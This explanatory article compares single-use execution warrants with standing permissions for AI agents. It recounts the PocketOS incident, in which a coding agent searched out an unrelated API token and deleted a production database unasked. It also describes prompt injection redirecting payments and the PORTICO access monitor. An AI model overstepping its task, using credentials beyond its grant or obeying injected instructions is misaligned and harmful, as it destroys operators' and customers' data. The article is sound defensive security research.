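# Single-use execution warrants for autonomous systems as an alternative to standing permissions

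## Standing permissions and single-use warrants

A single-use execution warrant authorizes a computer program to carry out one exact action, once, within a short time. It is meant for autonomous systems such as AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan their own steps and act through other software, for instance by sending money, changing a database or releasing new code. These agents normally work under standing permissions, which stay valid between tasks and which the holder can use repeatedly without a new decision by anyone. Examples include an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request to prove its rights), a role in a company's access system, and an open-ended approval. With warrants, the agent has no lasting power to act. It can propose a consequential action, and a separate person or service decides on that action alone.

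Proposals to use warrants for AI agents are recent. Most are preprints or individual drafts from 2026, and some were written by people who sell related products. The underlying ideas come from operating-system security, where researchers have asked since the 1960s how one program can act for another without gaining all of the other's powers.

### One invoice

Suppose a company's accounts agent has to pay one invoice of 4,200 euros to one supplier. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a key to the bank's payment interface. The agent can use that key to pay the invoice, but it can also pay the invoice twice, pay 42,000 euros, pay an account number that arrived by email this morning, or do any of these things next month, when nobody remembers that the key exists. Anyone who copies the key can do the same from another machine. The bank's software checks that the key is genuine, so all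 of these payments would pass the check.

To get a warrant, the agent first submits its proposed payment to an issuer, the person or service trusted to approve or reject the action and to create the warrant. The issuer is never the agent requesting the warrant.

| | Standing payment key | Warrant for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Every operation the key covers | One bank transfer |
| Target | Any account | The supplier's account |
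| Parameters | Any amount within the bank's limits | 4,200 euros, for this invoice number |
| Time | Until someone revokes the key | A few minutes |
| Holder | Anyone with a copy | The agent that holds a particular cryptographic key |
| Number of uses | Unlimited | One |

Exact-action binding ties a warrant to one operation with a fixed target and parameters. It usually does this through a cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. For a payment, the issuer arranges the operation, account, amount, currency and invoice number in an agreed order, computes the digest and signs it together with an expiry time and a unique serial number. When the agent requests the payment, the payment service computes the digest again from the request. If the amount or any other detail covered by the digest has changed, the two digests differ and the service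 refuses the request.

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp published by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a deployed system that signed the authorization and the request separately. Because the two were not securely linked, an attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The developers fixed the problem by using a single signature for both.

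Holder binding requires whoever presents the warrant to prove possession of a particular key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. Limiting the warrant to one use requires a different mechanism, because its signature remains valid after the first use. Presenting an authorization again after its use is called replay, and only a record of used warrants can stop it. The natural place for that record is the sink, the component that makes the effect real, which here is the bank's payment ledger. The sink is at the execution boundary, the last point at which the system can refuse a proposed action before it has an outside effect.

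A single-use warrant does not ensure that a payment is justified. If the issuer approves a forged invoice for 4,200 euros, the forger still receives that amount, but the warrant cannot be used for a second payment.

### Ambient authority, confused deputies and capabilities

Much software acts on ambient authority, meaning that a program can act because of the identity or environment it runs under, without naming the permission it relies on. For example, a script can pay suppliers simply because it runs on the finance server. The classic objection is the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This chiefly limits the damage from accidents and errors, and it also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Read strictly,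 the principle limits how long privileges last as well as their scope, so an agent whose job is to pay one invoice should have no payment privileges after paying it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a well-written program can do harm with ambient authority. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a directory called SYSX. Staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT in that directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing data, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name BILL gave it to the compiler. The operating system let the compiler open BILL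 because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's having two sources of authority, its license and its user, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler received its license. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. A ban on writing to other directories would block a useful feature, and a ban on SYSX would block people with legitimate access to it. A ban on BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the list with each new file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen boolean operators.

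His remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object named in it. Researchers at MIT had described the mechanism in 1966. Each computation carried a list of capabilities, and each entry pointed to one object and set out the permitted operations. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one ticket for STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a ticket for BILL could not make the compiler write there, since the ticket both identifies the file and authorizes the writing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in a formal model, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different. Capabilities also lend themselves to attenuation, which means deriving a narrower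 authorization from a broader one, never the reverse.

An ordinary capability is still a standing permission. Hardy's compiler could keep writing to STAT for as long as it held the capability, which was what Tymshare wanted. A capability for the supplier's account would keep the agent away from all other accounts but still let it pay that supplier every day.

### Agents that choose their own steps

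Tymshare's programmers could in principle have listed every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, although Hardy makes clear that this would have been tedious. Nobody can draw up such a list for an agent. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft from the same foundation, that agents built on language models choose their approach while they run, so the people who write the policy may be unable to foresee which permissions a task will need. An administrator who has to guess in advance has good reason to grant too much, because work stops when a permission is missing, and nobody notices an extra one. Bucci and colleagues rank granting too broad a scope at the outset as the most common failure in setting the limits of authority, though they give no count to support this.

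Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material they process, such as a web page, an email or the invoice itself. A line in the PDF with new bank details for the supplier may be enough to redirect a payment. The agent then resembles Hardy's compiler, because it uses the company's authority to send money to an account an outsider chose, and the payment passes the bank's check. Bucci and colleagues call this a new form of the confused deputy, in which a crafted input redirects the agent without breaking any access rule.

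*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, also addresses credential theft. An injected instruction can get a language model to reveal any key in the text it works from. The proposal therefore keeps keys in a wallet, a separate process that signs on the agent's behalf and never releases the keys. Similarly, a broker holds the real credentials for outside services and acts for the agent only when the agent presents valid authority.

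A third difficulty is that circumstances can change after someone approves a payment and before the agent makes it. The supplier may change banks, a colleague may pay the invoice by hand, or the company may cancel the order. Security engineers call the resulting fault TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use", and the interval the check-to-use gap. With a standing permission, the gap can last for months. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for credentials that still authorize actions after their purpose has ended. *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don’t care*, an April 2026 Help Net Security opinion piece about identity and access management (IAM), similarly argues that a check at login works tolerably well for people but badly for software that makes long chains of requests afterwards. The piece ends by promoting a product of the company Curity.

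Warrants deal with unforeseeable steps by delaying the decision until the agent proposes a specific action. The agent can plan freely, and the issuer rules on a payment only once the account number and amount are known. The issuer can then compare the account with the one on file, which nobody could have done when the company first gave the agent a payment key. Time can still pass between this check and the payment, but only as long as the warrant is valid.

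Single-use warrants require more decisions than standing permissions, and people tire if they have to make them all. Bucci and colleagues describe users who, overwhelmed by requests, grant broad authority to stop the interruptions, which brings the standing permission back. Saltzer and Schroeder had a related worry in 1975, when they listed ease of use among their design principles so that people would routinely apply protection correctly. Warrants therefore make most sense for consequential actions, with reading and drafting left under lighter controls. An automated issuer can handle the volume, but the protection then depends on the rules it applies.

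### The comparison with search warrants

The word "warrant" suggests a comparison with search law. In eighteenth-century Britain, general warrants allowed officers to search for people or papers that the warrants did not name. Customs officers in the American colonies held writs of assistance, which were standing permissions to look for smuggled goods wherever they suspected them and stayed in force until six months after the king's death. English judges condemned general warrants in the 1760s, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to specify the place to search and the things to seize. Under current US federal rules, officers have at most 14 days to carry out an ordinary search warrant and must then return it to the court with an inventory of what they took. They normally cannot use the same warrant for a second search a month later.

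Like an execution warrant, a specific search warrant names its object, sets a deadline, allows a single execution and requires a report afterwards. But officers searching a house use judgment about where to look, while a warrant for a transfer of 4,200 euros leaves the agent nothing to decide. A search warrant also overrides the rights of someone who has not consented, which is why the law requires a judge and evidence. An execution warrant passes on authority the company already had, and its issuer may be a few lines of code that apply a spending rule.

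Execution warrants differ most from police warrants in how they are enforced. Police without a valid warrant can still break down the door, and a court deals with the consequences later, perhaps by excluding the evidence. With an execution warrant, the sink is supposed to block a payment that lacks a valid warrant before it happens.

### Single-use capabilities in operating systems

Working operating systems have used authority that disappears on use for decades. KeyKOS, a capability system that began running production applications in January 1983, relied on it for ordinary communication between programs. In *KeyKOS Architecture*, Hardy (1985) calls capabilities keys. When one program calls another, the system suspends the caller and creates a resume key, which the called program uses to reply. The called program may also store the resume key or pass it to a third program, so several copies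 can exist at once. When any holder invokes one of them, the system replaces all resume keys to the waiting caller with null keys.

The reference manual for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with published mathematical proofs of correctness, lists "single-use reply capabilities" among its basic services. In the kernel's configuration for mixed-criticality systems, a call generates a "once-off reply capability", which the kernel stores in a reply object that the receiving program supplies, according to the seL4 release notes for an early version of that configuration. The documentation of L4Re, another operating-system framework, describes reply capabilities whose slot goes back to the allocator after use. If a program destroys a reply capability that is still valid, L4Re sends an error reply.

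These mechanisms show that single use is practical, at least on one machine. They add little overhead there because the kernel manages every capability itself and programs only refer to them, which is also how KeyKOS can void all copies at once. A warrant for a bank payment, however, is usually a signed file that travels between companies. No one can find and erase every copy, so the sink has to keep a record of the serial numbers it has already accepted. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a closer precedent in this respect, the one-time password. The user carries a list of passwords and crosses each one off after using it, as a defence where someone might watch the typing.

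Reply capabilities also lack exact-action binding. A resume key fixes who gets the answer and how many times, but the answer can be anything. This is like having permission to make one payment of any amount to a specific supplier.

### Four controls that people confuse

Security products for agents often advertise short-lived, narrowly scoped or "just-in-time" access. These differ from single-use warrants but are easily mistaken for them. The differences become clear when a bug or an injected instruction makes an agent request the same 4,200-euro payment twice within a minute.

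A short-lived credential stops working after a set time. If the payment key lasts fifteen minutes, a thief who finds it tomorrow cannot use it. However, both payments still go through, as would fifty others made within those fifteen minutes.

Task-scoped access limits the agent to what the task requires. Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of a holiday booking. A user gives a coordinating agent a signed token with a budget of 5,000 US dollars, and the coordinator gives a flight agent a narrower token for searching for flights and holding seats up to 1,500 dollars. After the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes these tokens and issues new ones that permit spending, with more precise amounts. For the invoice, such a token could restrict the agent to this supplier and to 4,200 euros per transfer. The second transfer meets both conditions, so the token would allow it. A cumulative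 budget of 4,200 euros would stop it, but the payment service would then have to record how much of the budget had been used.

Checking the policy each time the agent acts blocks a payment to a supplier the company removed from its approved list an hour ago, which neither expiry nor scope does. But if the policy allows payments under 5,000 euros to approved suppliers, the check will also approve a second request to pay the same invoice unless it consults a list of invoices already paid.

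When a consumable warrant is redeemed, the system records a change of state that makes the warrant unusable from then on, so a second request fails. This change is called consumption. It works alongside three other controls, since a warrant normally also expires soon, covers a narrow task and results from a fresh decision. Those three controls alone would not stop the warrant from being used again before it expires.

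A single-use warrant needs a record that the sink can reach at the moment of use. Subramanian and Sengupta describe the same trade-off for revocation, where a token that a service can validate entirely offline is very hard or impossible to revoke, but an online check adds delay to each transaction. They consider the delay acceptable in most cases, which seems right for a supplier payment but is less obvious for an agent that makes thousands of small changes an hour.

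### From proposal to record

A warrant keeps separate five stages that descriptions of automated systems often treat as one. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from the Chinese security company Havenlon that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes these stages: someone proposes a request, someone authorizes it, a component issues a command, the command reaches a boundary that can accept or refuse it, and the change of state occurs or does not. Wu, Wang and Zhang insist that permitting an action is different from the action occurring.

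A single-use warrant starts with a proposal, in which the agent submits the transfer of 4,200 euros with the supplier's account and the invoice number. The issuer decides whether to approve it, for example by comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the account with the one on file. If the issuer approves, it signs a warrant that contains the digest of this payment, a serial number, an expiry time and the key of the agent that may present it. At redemption, the agent presents the warrant and the payment request at the execution boundary, and the sink checks the signature, the time, the holder, the digest and whether the serial number is still unused. Consumption marks the serial number as spent and must be inseparable from the payment. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass, or a crash could leave the warrant spent and the supplier unpaid. Finally, the sink records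 which warrant it accepted or refused, who presented it and what happened.

These measures protect the account only if no other route leads to it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, meaning that every path to a protected effect passes through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as the main foundation of a protection system and extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. In Wu and colleagues' model of Havenlon's protocol, the ordinary route to a protected action needs the cooperation of five separately controlled domains, but a route through the replacement of a certificate needs only three. They leave open whether anyone can bypass the boundary in a deployed system. The accounts agent may have a simpler way around the check, such as the old payment key, if it is still valid and in a configuration file that the agent can read.

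## A deleted production database and the PORTICO experiment

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent found a key of this kind in a file and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. Railway answered with a statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides had a stake in the story, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells its services to people who build with agents. But their accounts agree on the main facts and print the same command.

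### What happened at PocketOS

The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from real customers. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided, without being asked, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. To do that, it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. The agent used it to send a single volumeDelete request. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held production data.

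The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to the Euronews report *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). Railway recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, and that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

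Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says nothing warned him that a token for domain work could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. An account token reaches everything the user has, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment in it. Outside applications can also obtain tokens with permissions the user grants one by one. Railway's *Public API Reference* described project tokens limited to one environment as early as August 2025. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

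Other customers had trouble with the same choice. In the support thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao reports success after switching from a workspace token to an account token on another participant's advice. jjao had not known that workspace tokens existed. A developer in this position learns that the broad token works and has little reason to look for a narrower one.

Crane's complaint is still partly right. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions no version restricted to domain changes. A project token for the production environment would have kept the agent out of other projects, but might well have let it delete this volume. A token for staging alone would have been safer but useless for managing the live service's domains.

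Railway's API also lacked safeguards that its website had. The website's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, while the API deleted it immediately, without asking for confirmation. Another customer had discovered this before PocketOS. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), that customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee answers that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent.

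The only safeguard that addressed destructive commands was a set of written instructions to the model. Cursor's rules told it not to run them unless the user explicitly asked, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the check belongs in the API and the token system. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text listing the rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is at least consistent with the task it was doing.

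### How a warrant would have changed the outcome

Exact-action binding alone would have stopped the deletion, because the digest in a warrant to add a domain would not have matched a request to delete a volume.

A short expiry would probably have prevented the deletion too. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives the token's age, so a limit of several months might have made no difference, but a permission valid for a few minutes would probably have expired before the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task.

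Limiting a token to one use gives little protection when that use can do all the damage. The agent needed only one call to delete the database, so a single-use token with the same permissions would have prevented the deletion only if Crane happened to have already used it to change a domain.

Holder binding would have helped only if PocketOS had kept the key out of the agent's reach. Developers often store keys and tokens on the same machine, and this agent was already searching the machine for credentials.

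With an outside issuer, the agent would have had to request a warrant for the deletion. A simple automated rule could then have refused any request to delete a production volume from a staging task. But the issuer would have had to check the volume's environment independently. If it had relied on the agent's description, it might have classified the volume as staging and approved the request.

A human approver could have made the same mistake. Judging by the agent's later explanation, it would have asked to delete a staging volume to fix a credential mismatch, and the request would have shown the volume as an identifier beginning 3d2c42fb. Some people would have hesitated at the word "delete", but others would have approved the request, especially after a day of routine ones. The warrant would then have named that volume, the digest would have matched, and Railway would have deleted the production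 database with proper authorization. An approver needs facts from Railway's own records, such as which service uses the volume and whether customers depend on it. Crane wanted the API to give this kind of warning.

PocketOS could not have introduced such warrants by itself, because Railway runs the software that deletes volumes and decides what that software accepts. Railway would also have had to stop accepting account tokens for deletions, or the token in the file would still have worked.

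Railway chose a different remedy and now keeps volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, according to its product announcement *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026). This is simpler than a warrant and protects customers even when someone approves a deletion by mistake. However, the deletion can still take a service offline, and a recovery period cannot help with actions that cannot be undone, such as sending customer records to a stranger. A delay at one provider also won't prevent similar accidents elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports a later case involving an agent with access to a production server.

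### Lingering authority and the PORTICO monitor

Crane created the PocketOS token for domain work, but it was not set to expire when that work ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a June preprint from the International University of La Rioja, studies a related problem in which an agent receives access for one part of a task and keeps it for the rest. It defines lingering authority as a temporary capability that stays available to the agent after the episode that justified it has closed. The paper also describes and tests PORTICO, a program that withdraws such access.

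PORTICO is a monitor between the language model that chooses each step and the tools that carry it out. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, what ends each grant and what is always forbidden. The monitor enforces the contract whatever reasons the model gives for requesting more access.

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to add a timeout option to a program. It starts with one source file, the file's test and permission to run that test. When it tries to read some notes on packaging, PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them. The change also affects a second source file, src/serialization.py, which the contract allows on request. The agent's access to this file goes through a cycle of request, grant and invocation:

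1. The agent requests access to the file. The request does not open it.
2. PORTICO checks the contract, finds a matching rule and issues a grant. From the next turn, the agent has one handle for reading the file and another for writing to it.
3. The agent invokes the tools through these handles and edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant before it considers the agent's next request.
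5. The agent presents an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses it.

A handle is a reference to a record that PORTICO keeps on its own side. It is valid for one task, one resource, one kind of effect and one epoch, the period during which the grant is open. A file's name may remain in the conversation after the grant closes, but the name alone gives no access. To regain access, the agent needs a new grant, which PORTICO issues only after a new event, such as a human approval or the start of another phase of the work.

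The conditions that end a grant are called closure predicates. In the example, the grant ends when the tests pass, the subgoal is complete, or the phase ends. PORTICO accepts these events only from sources the model cannot write to, such as a test that the monitor ran itself or a signal from the program coordinating the work. If the model writes that it has completed the subgoal, PORTICO logs the statement but does not change the grant.

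Santos-Grueiro expresses the check as a logical formula. In slightly simplified notation, a capability α can be used in state s if

global_ok(α) ∧ phase_ok(α, s) ∧ (initial(α) ∨ live(α, s)).

An agent can use a capability only if it breaks no general prohibition, suits the current phase, and either belongs to the agent's initial access or comes from a grant that is still open. After PORTICO registers the event that closes a grant, the agent can no longer use the capability α that came from it: α ∉ V_t for every t ≥ c, where V_t is the set of capabilities usable at turn t and c is the first turn after PORTICO registers the event. A later grant for the same file creates a new capability, so the old handle stays invalid.

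These handles differ from single-use warrants because, while the grant is open, the agent can write to the file any number of times and can write anything, including a security flaw. PORTICO therefore tests one feature that warrants also have, the withdrawal of authority when the reason for it has gone. Its grants are not tied to an exact action and do not expire after a single use.

### The comparison with grants that never closed

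To isolate the effect of withdrawing access, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that started with the same access as PORTICO and gave the agent the same grants at the same turns. It made the same decisions until closure, when it left the grants open. The experiment tested whether the agent could read a file again after the work that required it was over.

PORTICO refused all ten of these attempts, while the comparison system allowed them all. Both systems completed the task and stayed within the permitted scope in all ten runs. In this test, withdrawal blocked later access without reducing task success. The rereads did no measured harm, since the contract did not class them as forbidden effects.

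Further tests covered actions with outside effects. In six prepared cases, a script obtained permission to write to a file, used it once and tried to write again after closure. PORTICO blocked all six second writes, while the comparison system carried them all out. The result was the same in six cases where a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a malicious instruction to reuse an old handle. These cases included changes to files and version-control data, and network requests to dummy servers.

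The perfect split is not very surprising, since a system should refuse handles it has withdrawn and accept those it never withdrew. Santos-Grueiro calls the six prepared cases a check that the protocol works as specified, and he does not treat repeated runs as independent samples. The experiment shows that PORTICO implements withdrawal correctly and that the rest of its policy does not explain the result. It does not estimate how often agents reuse old access without being told to, or how much damage this causes in ordinary work.

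The larger tests compare PORTICO with more common arrangements, such as a fixed allowlist, which gives the agent the same approved tools and files for every task, and a sandbox, which confines what its programs can reach. Qwen3-Coder ran each of 68 prepared tasks five times.

| | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO, starting access only | PORTICO with grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
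| Violation rate, tasks with forbidden files or tools in reach | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Violation rate, coding tasks with misleading material | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Completion rate, repair tasks that often need extra access | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |

The zeros call for some caution because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what the scoring program should count as a violation. An error in the contract would have affected both. For the tests of access after closure, however, the scoring program used separate files that the monitor never read.

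The agent finished about a fifth of the repair tasks with only its starting access and 87% with grants, compared with 97% under the looser arrangements. Santos-Grueiro attributes the remaining failures to grants that were too narrow, access the agent had no way to request, overcautious blocking and erratic behaviour by the model. Whoever writes the contract has to guess what the agent will need, as an administrator does when setting standing permissions.

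In some tests on real software, withdrawing access kept agents from finishing their tasks. On copies of eight public Python projects, including Flask and Requests, agents completed all 14 tasks without a violation under every arrangement, including full access, so PORTICO had no violations to prevent. In a supplementary set, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while the system that left grants open succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed access before the agent had finished and gave it no approved way to regain access. The equal success in the ten-run comparison therefore does not hold for longer or less predictable work.

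Santos-Grueiro also tested whether it helps to hide unavailable actions from the model. In one variant, the model could still see and propose a wide range of actions, but PORTICO's rules decided which ran. Neither version carried out a forbidden action in 20 runs. The variant had 84 blocked proposals and PORTICO had 67, but in a second set of tasks the variant had 39 and PORTICO had 48. Refusing actions at execution was enough for security here, and the evidence that hiding options saves effort is mixed.

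PORTICO might have stopped the PocketOS deletion if Cursor had sent every command through it. Its general prohibitions can cover credential files and connections to undeclared servers, so it could have blocked the search for the token or the call to Railway. This protection would have existed only on the agent's side, since Railway would still have accepted the token from any other program. Santos-Grueiro excludes tools that bypass the monitor from his claims. If several requests can run at once, the monitor must also recheck a handle immediately before the action. Otherwise, an action permitted just before closure can still take effect afterwards.

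### Four harms of standing permissions

The incident and the experiment involve several kinds of harm, and a remedy for one may leave the others in place.

Excess scope means a permission covers more than the work requires. Crane needed to change domains, but his token gave access to his entire account. Railway now tells developers to "Choose the narrowest token that does the job", which limits the damage a misused token can do. The advice is harder to follow when no available token matches the job.

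Excess duration means that a permission lasts longer than the need for it. For outside applications, Railway already issues access tokens that expire after an hour, and the login code that an application exchanges for such a token works only once. However, an application can also receive a refresh token, which Railway describes as a way to keep access running without asking the user to log in again, so the application's access can last much longer than an hour. Even without renewal, a fixed time limit only roughly matches how long access is needed. A one-hour token may remain valid for 55 minutes after a five-minute job, or expire halfway through a long one. PORTICO's closure predicates match the length of the work more closely, provided that the contract identifies the right event.

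A permission can also be used for a purpose nobody had in mind when granting it, as when the compiler in Hardy's case overwrote the billing file. At PocketOS the token's scope was also too broad, but this kind of misuse can happen without excess scope. If Crane's token had been limited to domains, an agent trying to fix a connection error could still have used it to remove the address through which customers reached the service. That operation would have been within the token's scope and could have happened on the day Crane created the token. PORTICO has the same weakness while a grant is open, because permission to edit a file for one reason allows edits for any other. A warrant for one exact change removes most of this freedom, although the issuer may still misunderstand what the change is for.

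Finally, records may fail to show why access existed. Railway's API received a genuine token and a valid command, and as Abdelwahab explains, it treated the request like one from an automated deployment script. The command did not show that Crane had created the token for domain work, that the agent was supposed to work in staging or that nobody had asked for a deletion. Crane had to ask the agent, whose answer may not have been accurate. PORTICO records each grant, refusal and withdrawal with the task, phase, target and reason for the decision, and it does not accept the model's own rationale as grounds for access. A warrant system could record who approved the deletion and for which volume. If the approver thought the volume belonged to staging, the record should include that too, so that an investigator could find the mistake.

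## Tenuo warrants, which can be checked offline and used again

PORTICO keeps its grants in its own records, so a handle is useless anywhere else. Tenuo, a company that sells authorization software for AI agents, puts the permission in a signed token called a warrant, which the agent carries, so a service in another company can check it too. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) specifies the format. Niyikiza works at Tenuo and published the paper as an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues many of the internet's technical standards. Tenuo's GitHub page describes the format as "being standardized" in the IETF group responsible for OAuth, a common system for giving applications limited access to accounts, but the IETF lists the draft as an individual document with no standards stream.

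### Limits signed by the issuer, actions signed by the agent

A Tenuo warrant lists the tools its holder may use, such as a function for paying suppliers, and can limit the arguments, or values, the holder passes to each tool. The issuer can require an exact value, a value from a list or a number within a range, or can use a wildcard to allow any value. Once the issuer restricts any argument of a tool, a request must contain every argument the warrant names for that tool and no others. If the issuer fixes the account but forgets the amount, Tenuo will therefore refuse payments, which is safer than allowing payments of any size. A tool with no restrictions accepts any arguments.

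The warrant also has an identifier, an expiry time and the public key of its holder. The default lifetime in Tenuo's software library is five minutes and the maximum is 90 days. Niyikiza advises that the token an agent presents should last about as long as one tool call.

For each call, the agent signs a short proof with its private key. The proof contains the warrant's identifier, the tool, the arguments, the time and a fresh random number. Exact-action binding therefore comes from the agent's signature, while Tenuo's issuer signs a set of limits. In the warrant for the 4,200-euro invoice, the issuer signed a digest of one payment. Tenuo's limits allow just one action only if the issuer fixes every argument.

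A holder can derive a narrower warrant for another agent without contacting the issuer. If C stands for the set of tool calls a warrant permits, the rule for attenuation is

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

A child warrant cannot add a tool, loosen a limit or expire later than its parent. It contains a digest of the parent and a signature made with the parent holder's key. If a coordinating agent holds two similar warrants for different jobs, the digest prevents anyone from attaching a child of one to the other and confusing the record of which job justified the action. The issuer can also cap the number of successive derivations.

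The last agent in the chain presents all the warrants together with its proof. The service that checks them needs only the issuer's public key and does not have to contact the issuer. It starts with the issuer's warrant, verifies each signature and each narrowing in turn, and then compares the request with the final warrant and the proof. According to Tenuo, a check takes under 50 microseconds. OAuth's existing method for narrowing a token, by contrast, requires the holder to contact a central server at each step.

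On the OAuth group's mailing list, Madden (2026) objected that deriving a narrower token leaves the broader parent valid. In macaroons, an older token format, adding a restriction removes the cryptographic value that the broader version needs. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from presenting one of the parent tokens it had received. Niyikiza (2026) replied that parents stay valid on purpose, because a coordinator often gives narrow tokens to several agents while continuing to work itself. An agent with only a copy of the parent cannot use it without the parent holder's private key. But someone who steals that key has the parent's full authority until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

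### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose the accounts agent from the first example works under a coordinator, which receives a warrant each morning for paying approved suppliers. When an invoice is due, the coordinator derives a warrant for that payment, taking the account from the supplier's file and the amount from the purchase order. It gives this warrant to the accounts agent before the agent opens the invoice.

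| | Coordinator's warrant | Accounts agent's warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Any of the suppliers' accounts on file | This supplier's account |
| Amount | Up to 5,000 euros | 4,200 euros |
| Invoice number | Any | This invoice |
| Expiry | End of the day | Five minutes |

The agent then opens the PDF and finds a hidden instruction to send the money to a new account. If it obeys, the payment service compares the new account with the one in the warrant and rejects the payment, whatever explanation the agent gives. The agent also cannot derive a warrant for the new account, because that would break the attenuation rule.

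This applies Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy to a payment, because whoever grants the authority also names the object. Niyikiza warns that a token covering several objects still allows misuse within that set. If the agent had received the coordinator's warrant, an injected instruction could not have made it pay an outsider, but could have made it send 5,000 euros to the wrong supplier.

The protection depends on where the coordinator gets the account number. If it had copied the number from the invoice, the warrant would have authorized payment to the fraudster's account and the payment would have passed every check. In a comment on Hacker News, niyikiza says that people or fixed rules should narrow a warrant, never the language model. A coordinator that is a language model would therefore have to leave the choice of account to ordinary code. If the warrant names the supplier and the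 payment tool looks up the account after the check, anyone who can edit the supplier file can also redirect the money. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for finding the right account.

The limits guard against injected instructions, and they also stop a payment to an account number that the model has invented. If an attacker takes over the accounts agent, they contain the damage. Most of the evidence for this comes from Tenuo itself, whose attack tests include a proof signed with the wrong key and a proof in which an attacker has swapped the tool or arguments. On its GitHub page, Tenuo also describes the core attenuation rules as "formally verified". In the June draft, Niyikiza describes that work as still in progress and reports that an automated search had found no counterexample among cases of up to eight restrictions and eight values.

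### The second payment

A Tenuo warrant, like a task-scoped token, does not stop an agent from paying the same invoice twice. If the confirmation is lost, the agent can sign a new proof and try again two minutes later, and a service that checks only what the specification requires will pay again.

Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens do not restrict which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how many times, and the draft recommends other controls, such as rate limits and monitoring. Tenuo compares its warrants to a prepaid card rather than a corporate credit card. The comparison suits their narrow scope, but a warrant has no balance that falls with each use. One of the company's code samples limits each transfer to 1,000, so an agent could make ten transfers of that amount.

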